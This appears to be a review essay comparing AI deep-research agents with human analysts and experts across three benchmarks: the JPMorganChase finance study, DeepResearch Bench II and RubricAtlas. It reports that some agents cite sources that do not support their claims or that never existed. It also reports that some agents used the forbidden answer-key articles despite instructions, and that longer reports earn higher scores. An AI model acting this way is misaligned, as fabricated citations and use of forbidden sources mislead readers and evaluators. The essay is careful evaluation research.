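Chance probably accounts for much of the 80%, since many of the agents' averages are close to 2 (Fair). Correlation is more informative, because a judge can't score well on it by giving every report the same grade. GPT-5's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the experts', compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5's correlation ranged from 0.55 on Perplexity's reports to 0.84 on Grok's. GPT-5 can therefore tell better AI reports from worse ones reasonably well.

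This check covered only reports from the four agents, so nobody tested whether GPT-5 grades analysts' reports as experts would. The comparison between people and agents depends on that. GPT-5 could have graded every professional report a full grade too high without changing its agreement with experts on the AI reports. The check is also weakest at the top of the scale. Firm A's lead in depth rests on grades of Excellent, which the agents probably seldom got, so the experts had little opportunity to confirm that GPT-5 awards them correctly.

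GPT-5's grading doesn't appear to favour its own maker, since OpenAI's agent scored lower overall than Gemini and Perplexity's agent in both formats. A general preference for AI writing can't explain the human analysts' lead, because it would have made that lead smaller.

Firm A's score for assumptions is stranger, because the case studies praise the analysts' assumptions as well reasoned, yet GPT-5 gave them 1.91, slightly less than it gave Gemini's. Missing scenarios can't usually be the reason, since most of the firm's reports were rated Excellent for depth, which requires scenarios. Perhaps the reason is that the prompt tells GPT-5 to reward assumptions backed by historical figures, comparisons with similar companies or cited sources, and professional reports often lack citations. GPT-5 may be marking analysts down for not showing their sources, for example when someone who has followed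 a company for ten years writes down a growth rate without the link an agent would add. Having experts and GPT-5 grade the same human reports would show whether this is happening.

### Forecasts, target prices and recommendations

A well-argued report can still be wrong, so the study also compared forecasts with actual results, using the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. For each company, this measure divides the difference between the forecast and the actual value by the average of the two, then takes the mean over all companies. If an analyst forecasts revenue of $110 million and the company reports $100 million, the error is 10 / 105, or 9.5%.

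When earnings are small, a miss of a few cents can produce a very large error on this measure. A forecast of 10 cents a share against actual earnings of 30 cents gives an error of 100%. If the forecast is a profit and the result is a loss, the error is 200%, the maximum, however small the amounts. In an average over 25 companies, one such miss adds 8 percentage points.

Firm A's forecasts had an average error of 17.14%, close to Grok's 17.49%. A 51.93% error on free cash flow raised Firm A's average. Companies and analysts calculate free cash flow in several ways, so a mismatch in definitions might explain part of that error. If the six financial measures count equally, Firm A's error on the other five, which include revenue and earnings per share, averaged about 10%. On those same five, OpenAI's agent averaged 22%, Gemini 25% and Perplexity's agent 29%.

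Firm B forecast only revenue and earnings per share. Its error on earnings was 3.66%, compared with 10.28% for Perplexity's agent, the best of the four on earnings. Firm B's error on revenue was 21.74%, worse than that of every agent except Perplexity's. This is odd because earnings are what remains of revenue after costs, so a miss on revenue usually becomes a bigger miss on earnings. Some of the revenue comparisons may involve different periods or definitions. The averages are also unstable. For the same companies and quarters, Perplexity's error on earnings was 33.60% in Firm A's format and 10.28% in Firm B's.

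The results for share prices are mixed. Three months after publication, Firm B's valuations were off by 17.4% on average and those of OpenAI's agent by 16.3%. At six months, Firm B had the lowest error, 12.9%, ahead of Gemini's 16.0%. However, analysts usually set a target for the next 12 months, so both checks came before that period ended.

To compare recommendations, Haque and colleagues labeled a stock a "buy" if the writer valued it at least 10% above its price, and a "sell" if the writer valued it at least 10% below. This rule can assign analysts recommendations that they wouldn't make. In one professional report quoted in the appendix, a stock was worth buying only if it traded at least 18% below its estimated value when uncertainty was low, or 38% below when uncertainty was high.

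By this method, 83.3% of Firm B's buy and sell signals had the right direction after six months, compared with 75.0% for Gemini, the best agent. Firm B's percentages are consistent with a total of 18 signals, so a single stock would change its result by more than 5 points. Two of the study's tables also give different figures for OpenAI's agent at three months in Firm B's format, 81.8% and 60.9%. In Firm A's format, GPT-4o, a much simpler model with web search, got the direction right 84.2% of the time and beat the deep research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. This measure is weak evidence of research quality because a writer who recommends buying nearly everything will do well on it when most stocks are rising.

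Forecasts made before the outcomes are known test the agents more clearly, because no later information could have influenced them. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (Pan, Cui and Yang, 2026) examined 2,845 forecasts that Gemini Deep Research made between May and October 2025 about whether stocks in the Nasdaq 100 would rise or fall. Gemini did no better than chance over a week, a month or a quarter, and portfolios based on its forecasts did worse than the index. Its outlook followed the sentiment and visibility of its sources, neither of which predicted returns. Beating the market is extremely hard for people too, and the study had no analysts for comparison. But its results are a good reason to doubt that the agents' high directional scores in the JPMorganChase study reflect skill.

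### Citations and factual support

Haque and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each page the agents cited and decide whether it supported the claim. When a page wouldn't load, GPT-4o searched for the source. In Firm A's format, the sources supported 86.0% of the claims by OpenAI's agent, 75.6% of Perplexity's, 69.6% of Gemini's and 53.2% of Grok's. In Firm B's format, Gemini's share fell to 45.0%, mainly because 43.3% of its claims had links that were generic, changeable or inaccessible.

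These rankings differ greatly from those for writing and forecasting. GPT-5 graded Gemini's reports highest, but Gemini was only third for supported claims. Grok had the lowest forecast error of the agents in Firm A's format but the worst citations. A reader who trusts a report because it seems thorough could easily choose one whose claims are less well supported.

There were several kinds of failure. One report said the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price of a takeover, $35 billion, but linked to a press release that had never existed, according to the Internet Archive's records. A third gave the correct number of Amazon shares but cited an article that doesn't mention it. All three count against the agent, though only the first would give the reader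 a false belief about the company.

The analysts' reports needed a different test because they often have no citations. GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from each report and searched the web for evidence. For Firm A, it found support for 75.93% of the claims, could not verify 19.35% and marked 4.72% as errors. Haque and colleagues checked some of the supposed errors and found that most came from rounding or conflicting evidence. For instance, one report gave the price of an acquisition as $6 billion, while the official announcement implied $6.5 billion.

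OpenAI's agent scored 86.0% for accuracy and Firm A's analysts 75.93%, but the agent isn't necessarily more accurate, because the claims were checked differently. An agent's claim must be supported by the page it cites, while an analyst's claim can be supported by any page on the web. But an analyst may also use figures from a private database, which a web search won't find. The error rates are a little more comparable. Firm A's is 4.72%, well below the 11.2% of claims by OpenAI's agent that the study classes as hallucinated. However, that 11.2% can include true claims with bad citations, and different models checked the two sets of claims.

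The study reports that 51.08% of Firm B's claims were supported, 2.32% were unverifiable and 2.32% were wrong. These figures are unusable as printed because they add up to only about 56%. If the error rate is correct and the unverifiable rate is a misprint, about 47% of Firm B's claims were unverifiable. The human check does show that a client can trace an agent's claims much more easily than an analyst's, even if many of the agent's links turn out to be bad.

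### Whether newer agents have caught up

No one has repeated the comparison with Firm A and Firm B using agents from late 2026, but other financial benchmarks partly show how much has changed. *FinNextAssist* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on FinDeepResearch, a set of company analyses marked against experts' criteria. Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research scored 38.0%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had scored 36.2% and OpenAI's o3 agent 37.9%, according to figures that Haque and colleagues collected. One new generation of Gemini therefore raised the score only slightly.

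Li and colleagues then built a specialised agent with direct access to company filings and market data, and with programs that do the calculations outside the language model. It scored 48.5%. Its two financial sub-agents, one for tables and one for combining different kinds of data, raised its calculation score from 55.0 to 75.0. Its score for interpretation, the most demanding of the four skills tested, rose only from 20.6 to 20.9, still the highest of any system. Better data and arithmetic would fix many of the faults in the JPMorganChase case studies, such as growth rates that don't match a table, but they seem to help much less with interpreting the numbers.

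That agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. *Investor's Last Exam*, a benchmark from October 2026, includes a much stronger model. It also enforces its information cutoff in the database that the systems search, rather than through a prompt instruction. GPT-6 Astra came first among eleven systems with 68.1 overall, but scored only 52.5 on forecasts and financial models. The errors included poor assumptions about what drives a company's results and misreadings of what a calculated figure meant.

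## DeepResearch Bench II: expert articles used as answer keys

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Ruizhe Li et al., January 2026), from the team behind the original DeepResearch Bench, covers a much wider range of subjects. The team turned 132 expert articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria and marked eight agents' reports against them. OpenAI's agent did best, meeting 45.40% of the criteria, and the best newer systems have reached 51% to 56%. The scores measure how much of a single expert article each report reproduces.

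### From 132 articles to 9,430 criteria

The team searched journals, conference proceedings and institutional publications for open-access articles on questions the same as or similar to the original benchmark's 100 tasks. Experts usually spend weeks or months on articles like these, and reviewers and editors then check them. The team kept articles that drew on a lot of public information, involved substantial synthesis, and had findings that did not depend on laboratory experiments or heavy data processing. The 132 articles it kept cover 22 fields, and their subjects include the magnetic compass of birds, the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and the story elements of a genre of manga.

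Each article then went through four stages:

1. A language model read the article, or a part of it, and wrote a research task and a list of criteria.
2. The team ran its marking software on the article itself. If the article met fewer than 90% of the recall criteria or of the analysis criteria, the model had to write the task and criteria again.
3. Human annotators removed redundant or illogical criteria and clarified ambiguous wording.
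4. Specialists in the relevant fields reviewed everything, which took them more than 400 hours in total. They checked that the recall criteria were important to the task and relied on public information, and that the analysis criteria required reasoning and not just looking something up.

Four hundred hours is about three hours per task, or two and a half minutes per criterion. That is enough time to check a criterion against the article, but not to research whether other experts would answer differently.

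The instructions for the first stage include a worked example about Peter van Mensch, a Dutch museum scholar. The task asks for an account of his life, theories and influence, and a complete list of his major works. One recall criterion requires the report to state that he was born in 1947, another that he retired in 2011, and more than 30 others each require it to name one of his publications. An analysis criterion requires the report to explain that he wanted exhibitions to focus on interpretation instead of objects to strengthen the educational role of museums. A presentation criterion requires four sections.

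On average, a task has 53 criteria for recall, 13 for analysis and 6 for presentation. A report's score is the share of these criteria it meets, so recall accounts for about three quarters of the total and analysis for less than a fifth. The overall score therefore mostly measures how many of the expert article's facts the agent found and included.

### Why the human score is high by construction

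The second-stage test is a sensible way to catch criteria the model made up, but it also guarantees the human articles a high score. The source article met at least 90% of the recall and analysis criteria because the team rejected every set of criteria on which the article did worse. A mediocre article would pass just as easily, since the criteria are based on whatever the article contains.

The agents have to work out from the task alone which facts and conclusions the expert article included. In its instructions to the extracting model, the team describes the agent's goal as content "as similar as possible to the human article". A second expert who received only the task would have the same difficulty, and nobody has measured how well such experts would score. If they scored 85%, most of the gap between agents and experts would be real. If they scored about 50%, similar to the overlap that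 Wang and colleagues found in finance, OpenAI's agent would be nearly level with them.

The benchmark's articles would allow a rough check, because they include two reviews of metals for the wiring inside computer chips and two of exhausted T cells, immune cells that have lost much of their ability to fight disease. Where the tasks overlap, someone could mark each review against the criteria from the other. The pairs are not perfectly matched (one of the T-cell reviews concentrates on metabolism), so a low score would partly reflect a difference in subject. A better test would be to give a few of the tasks to new experts and mark their reports the same way as the agents'.

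### The January 2026 results

The agents were products available in November 2025:

| Agent | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 |
| Doubao | 34.83 | 49.43 | 83.51 | 40.99 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34.18 | 48.04 | 74.59 | 39.25 |
| Grok | 33.52 | 42.50 | 91.42 | 39.23 |
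| Perplexity | 33.05 | 44.47 | 79.34 | 38.58 |
| Tongyi | 22.95 | 35.89 | 86.13 | 29.89 |

The high presentation scores mean less than they seem to, because many of the criteria only check for a format the task requested, such as a table with certain columns. DeepResearch Bench II acknowledges that its presentation criteria mainly cover formatting and layout.

Scores also vary a lot between fields. OpenAI's agent met 53% of the criteria on the 15 finance and business tasks but only 35% on the 10 tasks about education and jobs. The other agents mostly did worse on education and jobs too, and the team found no significant sign that any agent was especially suited to particular fields, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and their criteria. Education may be harder to research, or the expert articles on it may include more points that another writer would leave out.

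All eight agents scored lower on recall than on analysis, by between 9 and 17 points. They missed most of the facts in the experts' articles but, in most cases, reached between 40% and 52% of the conclusions. The common view that agents gather information well but then fail to think about it does not fully explain these scores, because it implies that recall should be the higher of the two.

This doesn't prove that agents reason better than they search, because the two sets of criteria may not be equally difficult. A recall criterion often requires an exact number or the title of a specific publication, while a model can sometimes reach the conclusion in an analysis criterion from general knowledge, without finding the expert's evidence. The two scores may also be only weakly related, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 4 points lower than its Gemini 3 Pro agent on recall but 3 points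 higher on analysis.

The extracting model's instructions probably made analysis easier still. They allowed it to skip the more subjective parts of an article, on the grounds that another model would be unlikely to reproduce exactly the same analysis. That makes the marking fairer, but it may also exclude the passages where an expert's judgment is most distinctive. If experts do have an advantage in depth, the criteria could miss some of it.

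Recall also doesn't measure factual accuracy. A report gets zero on a criterion whether it gives the wrong figure or none, and a false claim that no criterion covers doesn't lower its score. A missing fact doesn't show where the agent went wrong, since the agent may never have found it or may have chosen to leave it out.

### How a defensible conclusion can fail

*DeepResearch Bench II* illustrates how specific a criterion should be with an example about workers leaving small cities. The report must state that the cause is a mismatch in job structure, meaning that the jobs on offer don't suit the workers who live there. A report that used good evidence to argue carefully that people leave mainly because of low wages and poor schools would fail this criterion. A weaker report that listed ten possible causes, including a job mismatch, without deciding between them would be more likely to pass.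 A long list is therefore a safer way to get a high score than a firm conclusion, even though weighing up the causes is a large part of what people mean by analytical depth.

DeepResearch Bench II rejects the broader wording "gave reasons for labor loss" because a judge could then check only that the report contains some reasons. It quotes, as an example, a criterion from HealthBench, a medical benchmark: "Briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants." A judge that doesn't already know the causes can't tell a correct list from an invented one. This problem is worse for deep research, where the judge model often doesn't know the answer. If the criterion contains the answer, the judge only has to compare it with what the report says. The bus rubric would no longer reward wrong prices if its first criterion stated the correct ones.

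This argument is very strong for facts. Only one year is correct for van Mensch's birth, so an agent that gives another should lose the point. The argument is weaker for explanations, because a social trend usually has several causes and experts may reasonably disagree about which matters most. The specialists who reviewed the criteria checked that each conclusion followed from the evidence, but the same evidence can support more than one conclusion. For questions like the one about small cities, a rubric could accept any of several explanations that the literature supports, though this would require more than one expert source per task.

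Choosing which facts to include raises a similar problem. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Meituan, describes how its agent handled a task on managing investment portfolios with AI. The agent planned 19 subsections on topics from classical theory to rebalancing, and added a missing topic, "Deep Portfolio Theory", to the plan. The finished report still failed some criteria because it left out Treynor, a pioneer in the theory of asset prices, and CPPI, a rule for moving money between risky and safe assets. A specialist might well want both in a review, but a good review could omit one to leave room for something else. The task is not supposed to list such names, because finding them is meant to be part of the test.

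### Source leakage

All 132 source articles are freely available online, so an agent could find the answer key during its research. The team could not control what the commercial agents searched for, so it could only name the source article in the prompt and tell them not to use it. It then checked the finished reports for citations of the article. If a sentence met a criterion but cited the article, the team gave it no credit and recorded a leak.

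The leakage rate was 13.20% for Qwen, 4.54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.67% for OpenAI and 0.24% for Grok, the lowest. These rates include only leaks that show up in the agents' citations. An agent could have read the article but cited one of its sources, or the agent's underlying model could have seen the article in training. Undetected leaks would raise the agents' scores and make their reports look closer to the expert articles than they are. The team recommends that developers who test their own agents block the articles in the search tool.

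### The judge's accuracy

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reports, checking the criteria in batches of 50, for about 25 cents per task. To check its judgments, human annotators graded ten AI-written reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them 91.75% of the time. The agreement rate was 89.45% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.36% for GPT-5.

*DeepResearch Bench II* gives no kappa for this test. If the ten reports met between 30% and 45% of their criteria, as the agents' overall scores suggest, chance would produce 50% to 58% agreement, and kappa would be roughly 0.8. That is well above the 0.49 in *RubricAtlas* and the average of 0.69 in *FinResearchBench II*. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result fits the paper's argument that a judge does better when the criterion contains the answer.

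The weak point is the team's use of a single accuracy figure for all the criteria. Most of the criteria concern recall, where matching a date or a number is easy. If Gemini was right about 95% of the recall and presentation criteria, for example, it would have been right about only 77% of the analysis criteria. Accuracy on the analysis criteria matters most for claims about depth, and ten reports with about 13 such criteria each would be a small sample for estimating it.

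A change of judge also moves the scores. Like the original benchmark, the sequel now has a leaderboard with GPT-5.5 as the judge. According to figures that *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces, OpenAI's o3 agent fell from 45.40 to 43.00 and Perplexity's from 38.58 to 33.65. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.0, so the old judge doesn't seem to have favoured Google's agents. The five agents with new scores stayed in the same order. Some of the drop may have a different cause, because the new scores ignore images in the reports.

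### Scores since January 2026

The claim that even the best agents meet fewer than half of the criteria was out of date within about two months. In March, *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II* (Biswas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 54.50 for NVIDIA's agent. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark from November, still lists the January scores for recall, with OpenAI's o3 agent in first place at 39.98.

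The most useful recent scores are those from Meituan's team in September 2026, because they include the split between recall and analysis. GPT-5.5 was the judge throughout, so the new scores are roughly comparable with the revised score for o3:

| Agent and model | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 46.42 | 60.69 | 83.13 | 51.35 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 44.37 | 51.15 | 81.02 | 48.18 |
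| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 41.97 | 52.26 | 86.98 | 47.16 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 41.75 | 51.28 | 84.81 | 46.72 |
| OpenAI (o3), 2025 reports | 38.05 | 46.37 | 83.49 | 43.00 |

Every agent still scores lower on recall than on analysis. From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's agent gained about 4 points on recall and 6 on analysis, which is modest for more than a year of progress. LongCat's 60.69 for analysis is far ahead of the others, but its developers ran the comparison, and not every agent has a score for every task. They also train their models on questions and criteria that they make from review articles, much as the benchmark's team did. This may have taught LongCat what a report usually needs to meet such criteria.

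Most of LongCat's lead seems to come from how it organises the work. An earlier version of the model scored 33.13 when it searched and then wrote the report in one go, and 48.68 with software that has several planners propose an outline, gives each section to a separate researcher and edits the result. Switching to the newer model added only 2.67 points. In another test, on selected tasks, simplifying the planning stage lowered the score by 4 points, while removing the editing stage lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. An agent can therefore gain a lot on this benchmark by planning broader coverage, and almost nothing by making the text more coherent. Meituan's team says its system puts coverage first and that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive as a result.

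Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data for training AI, has reported the highest scores. In August 2026, the top score on its leaderboard for *DeepResearch Bench II* was 56.1%, on 130 of the tasks and 9,287 criteria. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, as of 22 November, lists the model as Claude Opus 5. It is followed by three other Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 (55.0%), Sonnet 4.6 (53.3%) and Opus 5.5 (53.3%), and then by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (53.2%).

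The rise from 45.40 to 56.1 may reflect differences in test setup as well as progress. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* says the company ran every model once per task in its own research software, with a limit of 100 steps and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Opus 5 scored 8 points lower in Meituan's test, which used Anthropic's own research product. The choice of software and settings can evidently affect scores as much as a new generation of models.

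Mercor's top scores are also surprisingly close together. Sonnet 4.6 is an older and smaller model than Opus 5.5 but has the same score, and Opus 5.5 is slightly behind its predecessor, Opus 5. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Mercor lists Opus 5.5 at 98.2% and Opus 5 at 93.5%. The research software may be limiting the stronger models, and with only one run per task, small differences could easily be due to chance. Many of the criteria that the top models still fail may also depend on what one author happened to include, which a better model has no way of guessing. In that case, scores would level off far below 90%, even for an agent that researches and reasons as well as the experts do.

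## RubricAtlas: what thousands of analysts' reports have in common

A rubric made from one article reflects that author's choices about what to discuss. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published RubricAtlas, which avoids much of this problem by drawing its questions from 3,079 Chinese financial reports. A single analyst's report typically covers 54% of the questions for its type. The best of ten AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 for completeness under one AI judge and 50.6 under another. The analysts' coverage and the agents' completeness scores measure different things, and nobody scored the analysts' reports on the agents' scale.

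### From 3,079 reports to 921 questions

The reports came from 64 institutions between January and September 2026. They cover 31 industries and range from reviews of a company's latest earnings to long studies of a whole industry. AI models did most of the work of turning them into rubrics:

1. A model broke each report down into the questions it addresses and its conclusions.
2. Wang and colleagues sorted the reports into 99 research types. Each type is one kind of question within one industry, such as how oil and gas producers operate and create value. A type has between 10 and 60 reports, with a median of 30.
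3. Within each type, a model matched questions that different reports had put in different words, and a second model checked the matches. A question that appeared in fewer than three reports stayed only if it had distinct analytical value.
4. From the passages that answer each question, the models worked out what a complete answer has to deliver, without naming any company or date.
5. They split each of these required results into yes-or-no checkpoints. Many results also have a negative criterion, which describes a tempting substitute that doesn't count.

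This produced 921 questions, 2,784 required results and 8,160 checkpoints. A typical question comes from 14 reports by nine institutions, so most questions can't just reflect one firm's house style. Wang and colleagues call a question "consensus" if most reports of its type address it (503 questions) and "differentiating" if fewer do (418). A model screened the differentiating questions for analytical depth, and the team verified its results. Each differentiating question counts twice as much as a consensus question.

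The checkpoints specify what a report should analyse but leave the conclusion open. For the *DeepResearch Bench II* example about workers leaving small cities, a rubric in this style might require the report to name a main cause and compare it with others. Either low wages or a job mismatch would then be acceptable as the main cause.

### Scoring one answer about an oil company

One consensus question for oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give a firm an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it, each for a different firm. For example, one discusses the resources in a gas block, and another discusses a sales network that makes the business more stable.

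The question has three required results and nine checkpoints. Suppose that each result has three checkpoints and an agent's report earns these invented marks:

| Required result | Checkpoints met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names the firm's capabilities and gives figures that can be checked | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Compares the firm with named competitors on the same measures | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Explains what would preserve or erode the advantage | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
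| Average for the question | | 0.67 |

If the report had compared the firm only with an industry average, the negative criterion would have reduced the second score to 0 and the question's score to 0.44. In practice, the two judges found a negative criterion met in about 1% of cases or fewer.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the rubric has just one other question, a differentiating one on which the report scores 0.40. The consensus question has a weight of 10 and the differentiating question a weight of 20:

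completeness = 100 × (10 × 0.67 + 20 × 0.40) / 30 = 49

A real type has about nine questions. Because the method averages within each question, a question with 20 checkpoints counts no more than one with five. This prevents long lists of facts from dominating the total, as they do in *DeepResearch Bench II*.

### How much a single expert covers

For each type of report, Wang and colleagues calculated the share of that type's questions that each report addresses, then averaged the shares. The 54% figure is the median of the 99 averages, which ranged from 14% to 83%.

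An expert may leave a question out because of the report's purpose or length, rather than because they disagree about what matters. General company reports address 73% of the questions for their type, while retrospective reviews, which have a narrower purpose, address 33%. Length matters less, with 63% coverage for the longest third of reports and 50% for the shortest third. These figures are somewhat circular because each report influenced which questions entered the atlas, but removing a report's own contribution lowers median coverage only to 53%.

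On average, one report addresses 51% of the questions for its type, three reports of the same type together address 79%, and ten address 96%. After the first three reports, nearly all the gain comes from less common questions. A typical consensus question appears in 68% of reports, so if analysts chose their questions independently, three reports would all omit it 3% of the time. A typical differentiating question appears in 28% of reports, so under the same assumption three reports would all omit it 37% of the time.

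Researchers who study automatic summaries encountered this problem two decades ago. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau describe an official 2003 evaluation that scored people's 100-word summaries against another person's summary of the same articles. *DeepResearch Bench II* has no such check on a second human writer. In the 2003 evaluation, three people who summarized a set of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 out of 1. When Nenkova and Passonneau instead scored each summary against a pool of nine others, the person who had scored 0.10 did better than the other two and the writer whose summary had been the answer key.

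They found that four or five human summaries were enough for fairly stable rankings. Long reports should overlap more than these summaries did, because someone writing 100 words has to leave out almost everything. Still, the example shows how badly you can misjudge a competent person by grading them against a single answer key.

### Scoring agents on one report's questions

Each of the 99 tasks in RubricAtlas comes from one of the analysts' reports. Wang and colleagues turned the report's topic into a request that doesn't reveal its conclusions. To see how much the choice of report matters, they rescored the agents on each task using only the questions that the task's source report addresses. Average completeness rose by 10.5 points, and 9 of the 45 pairs of agents switched order, giving a Kendall's tau of only 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions.

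Any shorter list would have some of this effect. Random lists of the same length raised scores by 1.2 points and had a tau of 0.81. Lists that also had the same mix of consensus and differentiating questions raised scores by 5.6 points. About half of the 10.5 points comes from the length and mix of the list, mainly because a single report contains more of the common questions, which agents answer better. The other half may come from the request, since a topic taken from a report can lead agents to do the analyses in that report.

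A single expert's choices made the agents look better here, although they probably make agents look worse in *DeepResearch Bench II*. This is probably because Wang and colleagues changed only the list of questions and kept the general checkpoints, which any suitable competitor or cause can satisfy. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, agents may lose more points for giving different answers than for choosing different questions, but this experiment didn't test rubrics with specific answers.

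### Results for the ten agents

The agents worked with an information cutoff of 9 October 2026. The top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, had been released on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), so these results are far more current than those for the 2025 agents in the earlier financial studies. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models tested. The other, GPT-6 Luna, is described as a lower-tier model for common tasks in Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

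| Agent's model | Total, DeepSeek judge | Consensus | Differentiating | Total, GPT-6 Luna judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Pro | 57.0 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 | 65.5 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 66.1 | 50.4 | 47.5 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 56.0 | 64.6 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
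| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 49.9 | 59.4 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 42.2 |

(The consensus and differentiating scores are the DeepSeek judge's.)

Claude's 2-point lead over GLM could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. The next five are within 1.5 points of one another, but the gap between them and the bottom three is much clearer. No OpenAI model took part as an agent, and Google's entry was from its lighter Flash line, so the table doesn't rank the best systems from every company.

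Claude ran 53 searches and read 50 pages per report, compared with 13 and 5 for Gemini. But more browsing doesn't explain much of the difference in scores. On the same task, the correlation between pages read and completeness was 0.24 under the DeepSeek judge and 0.16 under Luna. The original report's title turned up in 5.4% of the agents' runs, with no detectable gain in score.

### What the less common questions show about depth

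All ten agents scored lower on differentiating questions than on consensus ones, by 12.9 points for Claude and 19.5 for Doubao. If the differentiating questions test deeper analysis, as Wang and colleagues intended, agents deliver less of it than of standard analysis.

Claude's lead comes from the differentiating questions, where it is 2.4 points ahead of the next-best agent. On consensus questions, Claude, GLM and Doubao are within 0.3 points of one another. An overall score can therefore hide differences in how far agents go beyond the routine parts of a report.

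But this is not evidence that people are better at depth. Analysts also skip these questions much more often than other questions, which is why they count as differentiating. A question may also be uncommon because it suits only some of the companies in a type. Nenkova and Passonneau gave the most weight to content that many people included, because they thought it mattered most, and RubricAtlas does the reverse. Both are reasonable, since a good report needs the essentials as well as something that others missed. Changing the definition of depth can also reverse the pattern. In *DRBench Pro*, depth means following chains of related facts, and Claude Opus 5 scored 61.9 for depth and 53.1 for breadth.

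### Why 54% and 59.5 are not rival scores

A report counts towards the 54% for every question it addresses, however briefly. But an agent that addresses a question might meet only two of the question's nine checkpoints and so earn only a fraction of the marks. Unlike the 54%, the agent's score also gives double weight to differentiating questions.

A rough calculation suggests that a typical analyst's report would score about 43 on the agents' scale. This assumes that it covers 68% of the consensus questions and 28% of the differentiating ones, the typical rates for each kind, and gets full marks on those questions and none on the rest. Real analysts wouldn't answer every question they covered perfectly, though they might pick up a few marks on questions they hadn't set out to address. Claude could easily score higher than the average analyst on this scale.

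Such a win would be weak evidence of skill, because the scale scores one report on questions drawn from about 30 reports. An analyst reviewing one quarter's earnings has no reason to answer all of them, and a client might not want to read a report that did. The agents also received requests that the team had checked against the rubric's scope, and the analysts never saw those requests. A fair test would give new analysts the same 99 requests.

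### Whether an analysis is present and whether it is sound

The two judges agreed on 85.4% of more than 81,000 checkpoint decisions, for a kappa of 0.71. That is higher than the average of 0.62 between the human analysts in *FinResearchBench II*, though the criteria there were different. GPT-6 Luna was stricter, answering yes 48% of the time compared with DeepSeek's 56%, and its scores were 8 points lower on average. Only 10 points separate the best agent from the worst under the DeepSeek judge, so switching judges changes scores by nearly as much as switching from the worst agent to the best. Agents' scores should therefore be compared with experts' scores only when both come from the same judge.

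The judges agreed much less on whether the analysis was sound. In a separate test, they looked for ten kinds of flaw, including calculations that can't be checked, exaggerated causes, missing steps in an inference and conclusions that go beyond their support. The median kappa was 0.16, and the highest, for calculations, was 0.29.

Some of this comes from how kappa is calculated. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) explain in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, especially if most cases fall into one category. For the rule that sources must be qualified to support the claims, the two judges gave the same answer on 96% of questions because neither often found a violation, but kappa was only 0.04.

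The judges still disagreed about which questions were flawed. Under the rule about sources, DeepSeek flagged 341 questions and Luna flagged 25, but both flagged only 8 of the same ones. They agreed more on calculations, where DeepSeek also flagged three quarters of the 1,194 questions that Luna flagged. But DeepSeek flagged another 2,132 that Luna accepted, so they seem to have had very different thresholds.

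Wang and colleagues point out that their rules leave terms like "overstated" for the judge to interpret. The settings may also have contributed to the disagreement, since DeepSeek used low reasoning effort for this test and Luna used high. Both judges are fairly cheap models, and stronger ones might agree more. The team sensibly kept these results out of the agents' scores, but that leaves a serious gap for anyone interested in analytical depth, because a report can get full marks for a comparison with competitors even if they are the wrong ones.

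The flaw counts also rank the agents differently from the completeness scores. Doubao had flaws in the smallest share of questions according to both judges, but it ranked only seventh for completeness under the DeepSeek judge. It may reason more carefully or make fewer ambitious claims that could be wrong.

### Length, padding and deletion

Longer reports tended to score higher, by about 6 points for each doubling of length under the DeepSeek judge and 4 under Luna. Claude wrote the longest reports, and length probably accounts for part of its lead. Among reports of similar length on the same task, Claude won 52% of its comparisons and GLM won 60%. But Claude still ranked first when Wang and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores for length.

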